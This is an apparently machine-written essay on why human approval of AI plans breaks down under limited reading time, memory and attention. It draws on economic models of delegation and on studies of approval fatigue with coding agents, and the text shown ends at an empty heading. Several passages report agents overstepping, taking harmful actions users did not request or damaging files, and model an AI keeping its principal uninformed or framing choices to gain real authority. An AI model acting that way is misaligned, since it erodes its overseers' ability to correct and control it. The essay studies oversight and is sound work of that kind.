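# Human attention and time as limits on approving complex AI plans

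## How far do AI plans exceed the time a person has to judge them?

People often control an AI system by letting it carry out a plan only if a person approves. This depends on the person understanding the plan well enough to reject a bad one, which is difficult because AI systems write much faster than people read. A system can produce a plan in minutes that would take a person days to review, and that person may also have other systems' plans waiting.

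The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf an AI acts and whose approval it seeks. A *plan* is a set of connected steps the AI proposes to take, including the choices within those steps. *Approval* is the principal's agreement to a plan while the principal can still refuse it. The principal's *attention budget* is the number of minutes of focused thought the principal can give to one decision, or to all decisions in a period. The *review load* is the number of hours needed to review what an AI produces, divided by the hours available for reviewing it. At a review load of 2, the principal has time to review only half the output.

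### What approval is for

Much research on AI safety aims at *intent alignment*, which means that the AI tries to do what its principal wants. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined alignment this way in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), and added that such an AI could still be wrong about what its principal wants. *Value alignment* is a more ambitious aim, under which the AI itself pursues what is good, or what the principal would value on reflection. A value-aligned AI could in theory act without anyone's approval, whereas an intent-aligned AI depends on its principal's answers, most of all when it knows things that the principal does not.

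Suppose the director of a charity asks an AI to move the payroll to a cheaper supplier. The AI finds that the cheapest contract drops a pension top-up for eleven part-time workers. The director has never heard of the top-up, so has no preference about it, but would have a strong one if told. The AI can guess that preference, but only the director's answer can test the guess directly. If the director signs the plan without reaching the page that mentions the top-up, the signature gives the AI no information about the director's preference.

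The director might miss that page because the plan is too long, or because it is a short plan but one of thirty that arrived that morning. The director might also read every line and fail to see how the lines combine, because the plan joins more facts than a person can hold in mind at once. A remedy for one of these limits may do nothing for another. For example, a good summary shortens the plan but doesn't reduce the number of requests, and extra time doesn't increase a person's working memory.

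### Reading, and reading for mistakes

Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, calculated that average from 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. Older people and people reading in a second language read more slowly. Textbooks long repeated a figure of 300, which came largely from short, easy passages. One influential test, which gave 309, lasted under two minutes and used texts at primary-school level.

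An approver has a harder job than most of the people in these studies, who were reading for general sense. Brysbaert's review includes two old American tests that are closer to an approver's job. Students had to find a word that spoiled the meaning of a paragraph, in passages that weren't easy. They read 212 words a minute on one test and between 130 and 154 on the other.

At 250 words a minute, a principal with ten minutes to judge a 100,000-word plan, about the length of a novel, can read 2,500 words. That is 2.5% of the plan, with no time left to think about it. Reading the whole plan once would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, or nearly 13 hours at the pace of the slowest error-hunting students. If a single sentence would change the principal's answer, and the principal opens pages at random, the chance of reaching it is 1 in 40. If the answer depends on three sentences in unrelated places,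 the chance of reaching all three is about 1 in 64,000. Real documents have headings, and a sensible reader goes to the risky parts first, so these odds are too pessimistic for a well-organised plan, but they are about right for a detail that no heading points to.

Reading faster doesn't help much. Brysbaert describes a 1982 experiment in which Ronald Carver presented 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words a minute. People understood less as the speed rose, and the number of thoughts they understood per minute peaked at 300 words a minute. A principal who skims at 450 words a minute would therefore get through 4.5% of the long plan instead of 2.5%, but take in less of each page. Psychologists call the general pattern the speed–accuracy trade-off, and have found it in tasks very different from reading at least since Robert Woodworth timed people's hand movements in 1899.

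Software engineers can measure how haste affects code review, because a fault that a reviewer misses often shows up later in testing. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) whose developers followed the Personal Software Process, a method in which people log their own time and faults and review their own work. The method recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines of code an hour. Reviews at or below that pace caught nearly two-thirds of the faults in designs and more than half of those in code. Pace still mattered after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in ability.

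So even at the slow pace recommended, more than a third of the design faults got through. In exercises from the same training scheme, reviews faster than the recommended limit removed between 42% and 49% of code faults, depending on the group, while reviews within it removed between 52% and 65%. The slower reviews caught more faults but were still far from reliable. These developers were also checking code they had just written, so they knew it better than a principal knows an AI's plan on first opening it.

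Professionals show a similar pattern. Over ten months, 50 developers at Cisco Systems reviewed every change to a conferencing product, a total of 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines, according to an account on the trade site CM Crossroads. Reviewers found fewer faults when they took on more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. Above 450 lines an hour, they found fewer faults per line than average in 87% of reviews. The company that wrote the account advises staying under 500 lines an hour, but it also sells the reviewing software, so its findings call for some care. In addition, nobody knew how many faults the code held, so some fast reviewers may have found few because there were few to find. Kemerer and Paulk's data support the same conclusion, though, and they had no tool to sell.

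Attention also declines over time. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist studying why radar operators missed submarines, had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that they missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and around a quarter or more in each half-hour after that. The Cisco reviewers tired after about an hour. Approving an AI's routine requests can be more like watching Mackworth's dial than reading a book, because harmful requests are rare and look much like the others, and users of coding agents approve the great majority of requests they see.

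### Facts that depend on each other

A reader can also fail to understand a short plan. In the payroll case, suppose the cheap contract is worth having only if the charity switches before the tax year ends. To switch, the charity needs records from the old supplier, who releases them only after a notice period. Shortening the notice period incurs a fee, which cancels the saving unless the part-time workers lose their pension top-up. Each of these facts takes one line. The director could read and accept them all in half a minute without seeing that the early switch takes pension money from the part-time workers.

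Nelson Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed experiments in which people could neither rehearse nor group items, and concluded that adults can hold about four chunks in mind at once, typically three to five. A chunk is whatever a person's existing knowledge lets them treat as one unit. A pensions lawyer may hold the whole payroll problem in one or two chunks, while the director needs five or six. Expertise therefore lets people hold more of a plan in mind, but only if it resembles plans they already know, and part of the value of a capable AI is that it finds unfamiliar ones.

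Cowan's number concerns items, while Graeme Halford and colleagues more directly tested how well people handle connections between variables in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005). They asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on the values of all the others, so they couldn't solve the problem one piece at a time. People were slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance.

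A principal can get around some of this by drawing the dependencies on paper and coming back to them the next day. That relieves the strain on memory but takes a lot of time. A plan with 50 steps has 1,225 pairs of steps, and checking each pair for conflicts at ten seconds a pair takes about three and a half hours. Some conflicts, like the one in the payroll plan, appear only when three or more steps are combined. Fifty steps make 19,600 triples, which would take about 54 hours at the same pace. Most of these combinations are harmless, but the principal doesn't know in advance which ones can be skipped.

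### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people can use information at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. To get this figure, they work out how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task.

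An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist processes about 10 bits a second. A Rubik's cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so a champion who studied one for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded took in 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. The record for memorising binary digits is about 5 bits a second, and the record for a shuffled pack of cards is about 18.

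Zheng and Meister's table puts reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, above their overall figure of 10. A factor of three or four matters little to their question of why behaviour runs a hundred million times slower than the senses. But for someone approving a plan, a factor of four is the difference between two hours and a full working day, so Brysbaert's words per minute are the better guide to how long a plan takes to read.

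Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. If those are counted, he told *The New York Times*, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate" (quoted in the blog post *Humans (seem to) process information at 10 bits per second*, 2024). He accepted the argument for conscious tasks, however, and judging a plan is a conscious task.

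*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimated rate covers only information that changes the outcome of the task. Striking a key slightly harder doesn't count, because the text stays the same. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, objects that simple laboratory choices understate how rich experience is. Somebody who sorts pictures into cats and dogs also sees the fur, the sofa and the light from the window. That is true, but it doesn't change the estimate, because the rate isn't a measure of everything a person experiences. The same rule applies to approval. A director may come away from a plan with a vivid sense of it, but the pension top-up counts only if it can affect whether the director approves the plan.

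If the estimate is even roughly right, better screens or a direct connection to the brain would not speed up judgment much. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made that point to Scientific American, describing the limit as "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation". Meister told the same magazine that the gap would look smaller if people could think a thousand thoughts in parallel, and that nobody knows why they can't. Even when an AI company runs a thousand agents in parallel, a single principal still has to take their questions one at a time.

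### When requests arrive faster than answers

A queue of requests behaves worse than intuition suggests. Write ρ for the review load, and suppose that requests arrive at random and that the time each one takes also varies at random around some average. A standard result of queueing theory then gives the average wait before the principal even starts on a request:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × average review time

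If a review takes ten minutes on average, a review load of 0.5 means an average wait of ten minutes. At 0.8 the wait is 40 minutes. At 0.9 it is an hour and a half, even though the principal still has a tenth of the day to spare and seems to be coping. At 1 or more, the queue grows for as long as requests keep coming. The quickest way to shorten it is to give each request less thought. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, observed that attention runs short when information is plentiful, and here that shortage leaves agents idle while they wait for approval.

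Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has compared the hours its employees work with the hours their AI agents work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Agent hours had overtaken human hours only in March, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. In the company's research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1.

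That last figure comes from Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a detailed Korean summary that also explains the counting rules. The researchers added up the time of every subagent (a helper that an agent starts for part of a job), so ten subagents working for an hour count as ten hours. They left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They calculated human time by multiplying the number of employees by 40 hours a week, which overstates the ratio if people at Anthropic work longer than that. Different rules would give a different number, so 6 to 1 is a rough estimate.

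In interactive sessions, an agent was waiting for a person about 80% of the elapsed time. An agent waits while its user reviews its work, but also while the user eats lunch or talks to a different agent, so the share shows that people set the pace but not how much reviewing they do. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a blog post by a writer on software failures, also notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

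The reading estimate is more directly relevant to approval. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long a person would need to read the text that an employee's agents produced in a week, assuming 0.75 words per token (the unit in which language models produce text) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department. The word counts below follow from the same assumptions, and the review load assumes a 40-hour week spent only on reading.

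| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Words that implies | Review load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | 0.3 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 0.65 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 1.1 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6.4 million | 10.6 |

An engineer who read for all 168 hours of the week could get through about 40% of it. In marketing, reading everything is still possible, but it amounts to nearly two novels' worth of text a week.

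Both assumptions are somewhat generous about how much people can review. The pace of 250 words a minute is for prose, and much of what engineers' agents write is presumably code. If a line of code holds about ten words, Kemerer and Paulk's 200 lines an hour is 2,000 words an hour, compared with 15,000 for prose. At that speed, inspecting even a tenth of the engineers' 6.4 million words would take around 320 hours a week.

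However, nobody needs to read all of the output. It can include progress notes and abandoned drafts, and Anthropic's engineers evidently get by without reading most of what their agents produce. Park's summary describes a comparison of agent-written and handwritten code, matched by person, month and directory, in which people deleted or reverted the agents' code no more often than their own. That is decent evidence that a lot of unread output does no visible harm, at least in a codebase with tests and other safeguards. It's weaker evidence about plans, because people delete or revert something only after somebody notices a problem, and a choice like the pension top-up can stand for years without anyone noticing that it was made.

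To manage the flow, employees have devoted more of their interactive sessions to what the study calls meta-work, such as writing instructions for agents or building tools to monitor them. The share rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. An automatic classifier made these judgments from a sample of one-line chat summaries, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Hochstein cites one engineer's complaint that the agents present every request with the same urgency, as though opening a juice box mattered as much as a cut and bleeding finger. When a queue is badly sorted, the approver has to spend attention working out which requests matter.

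All of this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which sells the product in question and has organised its work around it more than almost any other employer. Anthropic released charts and totals without the underlying data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The company also tripled in size within a year, which makes it harder to interpret trends in how its people work. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may be a leading indicator for the wider economy. In 2026, staff at a hospital or a ministry probably have far less to review than Anthropic's engineers, and their load is perhaps closer to that of Anthropic's marketing department.

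### Wiener and Bainbridge

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), when the leading example of a learning machine was a draughts program that had learned to beat its creator, Arthur Samuel. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but he worried that they would understand it too late. Human criticism of machines, he wrote, "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

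Samuel published a refutation in the same journal a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out the intentions of the people who program it. That may answer the fear of machines with ambitions, but it doesn't resolve the point about timing, because a program that follows its instructions exactly can still finish before anyone has worked out what they imply.

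In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the role of operators in automated industrial plants. Engineers install a computer because it makes decisions faster than an operator and weighs more factors, then ask the operator to make sure it decides well. The operator can't follow the decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging the results either. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. She also cited vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. She expected the problem to get worse, because operators who only monitor lose practice at the work itself. The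 first supervisors of an automatic plant had experience running it by hand, which later generations would lack.

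## What should a person do when there is too much to read?

A principal who can't read everything has to decide with an incomplete understanding. Standard economic theory in the 1950s was little help to such a person, because it assumed that a rational chooser knew the options, could predict the outcome of each, and picked the best. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complicated. He asked what someone with limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate could sensibly do. His approach got the name *bounded rationality* two years later, according to Competition Policy International, a journal that reprinted the article.

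### Settling for good enough

Simon's main suggestion was to take the first option that is good enough rather than search for the best one. He later called this *satisficing*. He imagined someone selling a house who regards any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory. Simon argued that this can be rational even though the seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, because offers often come one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller can also raise the threshold when good offers are easy to find and lower it when they are rare.

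This can save a lot of thinking. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10<sup>24</sup> possible sequences for the next 16 moves. In two positions, Simon looked only for a line that led to a clearly won game, and he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

Satisficing depends on being able to recognise a good outcome with little effort. A chess player can often do that, but an approver may not. When a choice involves several goals, Simon's rule is to set a threshold for each and accept an option that meets them all. The director in the payroll example might set thresholds for price, reliability and switching date, and the cheap contract meets all three. The director sets no threshold for the pension top-up because they have never heard of it. Satisficing therefore saves effort on the goals an approver has thought of but does not protect the others.

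### Attention as the scarce resource

Simon turned to organisations in a 1971 essay, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. He wrote that an abundance of information makes attention scarce, just as an abundance of rabbits makes lettuce scarce. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes his point that most of the burden of information falls on the people who receive it.

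*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes one of Simon's examples, a foreign ministry whose teleprinters fell behind whenever there was a lot of news. The ministry bought much faster printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the minister and the staff could read the extra dispatches.

Simon proposed that a new computer or department saves attention only if it absorbs more information "previously received by others" than it produces. The blog post *Information and Attention* gives the full rule and Simon's name for a system that passes, an "information condenser". For AI plans, this means that what the AI reads counts only if it replaces reading a person would have done. Suppose a director was going to read 300 pages of supplier contracts. An AI that reads them and returns five pages saves the director 295 pages of reading. But if the director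 was going to stay with the old supplier and read nothing, the AI has added five pages to read.

Many agent proposals are probably the second sort, since nobody would have written them by hand. Developers have little reason to correct this while they judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and throughput, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes.

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the same panel as Simon, thought Simon too willing to throw information away. He wanted some redundancy, so that a single filter couldn't remove something important. His worry is a fair one when people rely on one AI to condense everything. Simon also offered a simpler remedy, his father's rule: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." People can't always refute a fast talker on the spot, but they often find the flaw in the argument the next day.

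### When reading a plan pays

Suppose a share *q* of plans is bad, and a review catches a bad one with probability *d*. A bad plan that goes ahead costs *L*, and a review costs *c*. A principal who approves without reading expects to lose *qL* per plan. A principal who reads first pays *c*, and still expects to lose *q*(1 − *d*)*L* from bad plans that slip through. Reading is the cheaper policy when

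*c* < *q* × *d* × *L*

If 1% of plans are bad, a review catches half of them, and each bad one it misses costs $100,000, then a review is worth up to $500, or five hours of the principal's time at $100 an hour.

Now suppose that the AI improves until only one plan in 1,000 is bad, and the principal starts using it for ten times as many plans. A review is now worth only $50. If it costs $200, the principal should stop reviewing plans, although reviewing every plan was worthwhile before. The 100 plans before the change and the 1,000 plans after it each include one bad plan on average. Review used to catch the bad plan half the time, so expected losses were $50,000. Without review they double to $100,000, even though each plan is ten times less likely to be bad.

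Continuing the reviews would be worse, because 1,000 of them cost $200,000 and prevent $50,000 of losses. The loss per plan has also fallen from $500 to $100, so the principal comes out ahead if the 900 extra plans are valuable enough. That may well be a good bargain for payroll contracts, but it looks much worse if one bad plan can do damage that money can't repair. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same pressure across an economy, where the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of having a person check the result, so firms put more unchecked work into use.

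The principal could also read for less time instead of stopping. Suppose a review catches half the bad plans in about three and a half hours, and half of the remainder in the next three and a half. If 1% of plans are bad, the best reading time is about three and a half hours. It falls to zero once only 0.5% are bad. At 0.1%, even the first hour costs $100 and prevents only $18 of expected loss.

Reviewers also wrongly refuse some good plans. If a reviewer refuses 2% of good plans, each worth $10,000, the loss is nearly $200 per plan reviewed, or about 40% of the $500.

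A more basic difficulty is that the principal has to know *q*. Simon argued that people generally don't know what searching will cost them, and an approver is no better informed about what reading will gain. A principal who has stopped reading may not notice that plans have got worse. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, recommends at least about 3/*q*† clean audits before anyone skips review, where *q*† is the error rate below which skipping is acceptable. With a $200 review and the other figures above, *q*† is 0.4%, so the principal needs 750 clean audits. If the true rate were 0.4%, a run that long without a bad plan would happen only about 5% of the time. An auditor who catches half the bad plans needs 1,500 clean audits.

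Guessing too low can lose more time than it saves. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the share of briefs that went out to clients with an incorrect number rose from zero to 22.5%. The experiment's prompt counted each such error as 600 lost minutes, which works out at an average loss of 135 minutes per draft.

The principal can do better by sorting the plans. Suppose a warning signal flags 50 of the 1,000 plans, and those 50 contain the bad one 80% of the time. Reviewing a flagged plan is then worth $800, and reviewing any other is worth about $10. Checking only the flagged plans costs $10,000 and cuts expected losses from $100,000 to $60,000. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, offers some evidence that such signals help. When the tool gave no confidence signal, reviewers had no safe basis for skipping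 anything. Requiring it to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share that needed review to 49%, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations.

### Rational inattention

Economists have a more general theory of how closely to look. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models people whose actions can draw on only a limited amount of information about the world. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applies the idea to choices between separate options. Its decision-maker starts with beliefs about the options and can ask any question before choosing, but loses a fixed amount of utility for each unit of uncertainty removed.

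For an approver with two possible answers, let *v* be what a plan is really worth, and let rejection be worth zero. Their formula becomes

P(approve, given *v*) = *p*e<sup>*v*/λ</sup> / (*p*e<sup>*v*/λ</sup> + 1 − *p*)

λ is the effort needed to take in one unit of information (about 1.44 bits), and *p* is the share of all plans that the person approves. The plan's true value determines the person's answer when λ is low. When λ is high, the answer depends mostly on *p*, which depends on what the person believed before looking at the plan.

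The best value of *p* can be 1, which means approving every plan without reading it. Matějka and McKay's equations imply that this happens when the average of e<sup>−*v*/λ</sup> across plans is no more than 1. Suppose a good plan gains $10,000, a bad one loses $100,000, and 1% of plans are bad. If information costs $14,000 a bit, the best policy is to spend about $500 of attention on each plan, approving 99% of the good ones and 27% of the bad ones. If it costs more than about $20,500 a bit, it is best to approve every plan without reading it.

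These prices seem absurdly high for a person who can handle around 10 bits a second because they cover only information about whether the plan is good. When 99% of plans are good, learning for certain whether a plan is good removes just 0.08 bits of uncertainty. But a 100,000-word plan contains roughly 500,000 bits, and a reader who doesn't know where any problems are has to go through all of them. At $100 an hour, one reading costs $667, or about $8,000 per useful bit even if it settles the question. When 99.9% of plans are good, the same reading can remove only 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so it costs about $58,000 per useful bit, while the price at which the principal should stop looking falls to about $11,300.

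The theory supports approving long, usually safe plans unread, but mainly because reading is a very inefficient way to find out whether a plan is safe. Matějka and McKay's decision-maker could ask directly whether the plan takes money from anyone who hasn't agreed to it, and spend attention only on the answer. If principals could get reliable answers to questions like that, checking plans before approving them would often be worthwhile again.

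The theory also implies that people look harder when more is at stake. Multiplying all the gains and losses by ten would have the same effect on choices as cutting the effort of getting information to a tenth. But in an experiment reported in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, Caplin and Dean found that subjects' mistakes responded less to incentives than the standard model implies. Approvers may therefore not slow down for big decisions as much as their organisation expects.

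Approvers have even less reason to read when other people bear the loss. If a bad plan costs $100,000 but the approver pays only a tenth of that, a review worth $500 in total is worth $50 to the approver. In the payroll case, the eleven part-time workers lose the money, and the director loses little unless somebody complains. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that skimming code is rational, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of missing something feel remote.

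### Formal and real authority

If the principal stops reading, the agent in effect makes the decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A well-informed boss has both, but a poorly informed one accepts the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse, which gives the subordinate real authority.

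In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects that look identical until someone investigates. The principal's favourite is worth *B* to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth *b* to the agent. Their interests partly overlap, so on average the agent's favourite gives the principal α*B*, and the principal's favourite gives the agent β*b*. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and they measure how far the two parties agree. By making an effort, the principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Their payoffs are

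principal: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − cost of the principal's effort

agent: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − cost of the agent's effort

An informed principal chooses the option they prefer. If only the agent is informed, the agent's preferred option goes ahead, and if neither is informed, nothing happens. The principal therefore investigates less when the agent is capable and shares the principal's interests, and the agent investigates less when the principal is likely to overrule the result.

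Overload makes it harder for the principal to study projects, so *E* falls and real authority moves to the agent. The principal then endorses more projects that suit the agent better. But Aghion and Tirole also find that an agent who expects less interference shows more initiative, and so discovers good projects more often. Either effect can be larger.

The table shows an example with *B* = $100,000 and α = 0.6. The principal's effort costs $75,000 × *E*<sup>2</sup> at first, and twice that under overload. The human agent's effort is *e* = 1 − *E*, while the AI investigates equally well whatever the principal does.

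| | Principal informed | Agent informed | Agent's favourite goes ahead | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agent, normal load | 44% | 56% | 31% | $48,100 |
| Human agent, overload | 17% | 83% | 69% | $54,200 |
| AI agent, normal load | 31% | 90% | 62% | $61,100 |
| AI agent, overload | 15% | 90% | 76% | $57,500 |

When the agent is human, the principal gains from being too busy to interfere. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to give its managers somewhat too many subordinates, because overload makes a manager's promise to leave people alone believable, while a promise to spend the time on leisure would not be. When the agent is an AI system, overload brings only a loss, because the system normally searches as thoroughly as its operator pays for, even if the principal refused its last ten proposals. A firm using AI agents should stop adding them once the next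 one earns less than the attention it takes up is worth.

Like overload, a short deadline makes a principal more likely to approve a plan after a cursory look. Adding approvers may not help, because if several equal partners share the gains, each has less reason to investigate and may leave it to the others. In the model, this outweighs the benefit of having more people check unless each additional bit of effort is much more burdensome than the last.

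### Where the model fits AI badly

Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed and known to the principal. Nobody can state α with confidence for an AI agent, and it may change with the task or the next version of the model. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that agents acting for other people and organisations will bring objectives the principal doesn't know. A mistake about α matters because the principal decides how much to look based on what they believe α to be. If the overloaded principal in the table believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.3, they will be informed 6% of the time, when 24% would be best.

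*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes letting the agent's authority grow or shrink with its record. That should work where bad results show up quickly. It would do little about the pension top-up, whose loss might go unnoticed until somebody retires.

In the model, the agent also has a motive to keep the principal uninformed. A subordinate gains by making the principal's investigation easier only if β is greater than *e*. For a very capable AI, *e* is close to 1, so it would gain by informing the principal only if their interests were almost identical. A fully intent-aligned AI would have no such motive, because it would prefer the same option as the principal. But approval is meant to be a safeguard against an AI that isn't aligned, and the principal can't count on that AI's help. The agent can also influence the decision without hiding anything. *Behavioural feasible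 set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI and points out that a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

Finally, accepting the agent's proposal unread makes sense in the model because the agent's favourite is, on average, better for the principal than doing nothing. If an AI's plan might be disastrous, an uninformed principal may do better to refuse it. Aghion and Tirole mention a middle course in a footnote, for cases where one of the projects would harm the principal and the agent can supply evidence that the principal can verify at once. The principal can withhold approval until the agent has ruled that project out, then approve the agent's choice without investigating the rest. The director could use this method on the payroll plan, but would first have to think to ask about pensions.

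## What do people approve when AI agents ask them?

Most of the evidence about approval comes from programmers, who were among the first people to answer an AI's requests all day at work. A coding agent such as Claude Code reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it stops before many of these actions, shows the user the command and waits for permission. A user can get dozens or even hundreds of these requests in a working day.

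### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested how well people handle such requests and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that the study was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

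Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, a separate AI model that judges each action, which blocked 89% of them. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and missed six that testers had refused.

The testers were working in a practice project rather than their own code, so they had less to protect and may have assumed that the organisers had made everything safe. But people usually take more care when they know they're being assessed, so it's hard to say whether the setting made the result look better or worse. The fall during a session is also hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers had answered 50 requests before the dangerous one appeared, or whether the timing was random. If fast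 clickers answered more requests before seeing it, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

Anthropic also had a stake in the study's findings, which it published to explain why Claude Code would stop asking for most permissions by default. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious. It reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and called the change "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

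Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve almost 60% of them, so these doubts don't change the overall conclusion. Evidence from real projects supports it too. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because an AI model did the grading and users may have picked different modes for different work. By the rule for when a review is worthwhile, a reviewer who catches 5% of bad requests is worth a tenth as much as one who catches half.

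### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* occurs when people answer so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One developer, interviewed separately, said that approving everything by hand defeats the point of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

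Careful reading may not be enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request included too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the line on the screen doesn't show what the script will do.

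People can do much better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as payments and deletions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who judged every action individually blocked roughly 60% of these. But the day was short, the requests described each action instead of showing code, and more than a third of the actions were bad, which gave people good reason to stay alert.

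Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance telling the system to allow, forbid or ask about each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group answered 11 requests on average instead of 18, yet blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead when the system asked them. So fewer requests didn't make people more careful here. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment can't identify the cause because Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways.

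### Requests and plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in everyday use. Careful reviewers could also have a high approval rate. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. The 97% is worrying mainly because people in the experiment also approved most of the dangerous requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

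Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole job before starting. Users reject 39% of these plans, which is 13 times the rejection rate for single requests. This suggests that people object more often when asked a few large questions than when asked many small ones. That also makes sense when attention is limited, since one decision about a plan can settle dozens of later steps.

However, plans differ from permission requests in more than size. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most permission requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans give people much more information. Plans also arrive less often, and usually before the agent has done any work that a refusal would waste. Anthropic's figures can't show how much each difference contributes.

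They also don't show how many bad plans people catch. A user who rejects a plan may have spotted a disastrous mistake or may prefer a different approach. Developers often go through several versions of a plan with an agent, so many rejections are probably ordinary revisions. Approvals are just as ambiguous, because a user can approve a plan without reading it, as the charity director might. To find out how well people review plans, researchers have to give them plans with known faults.

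### Plans with known faults

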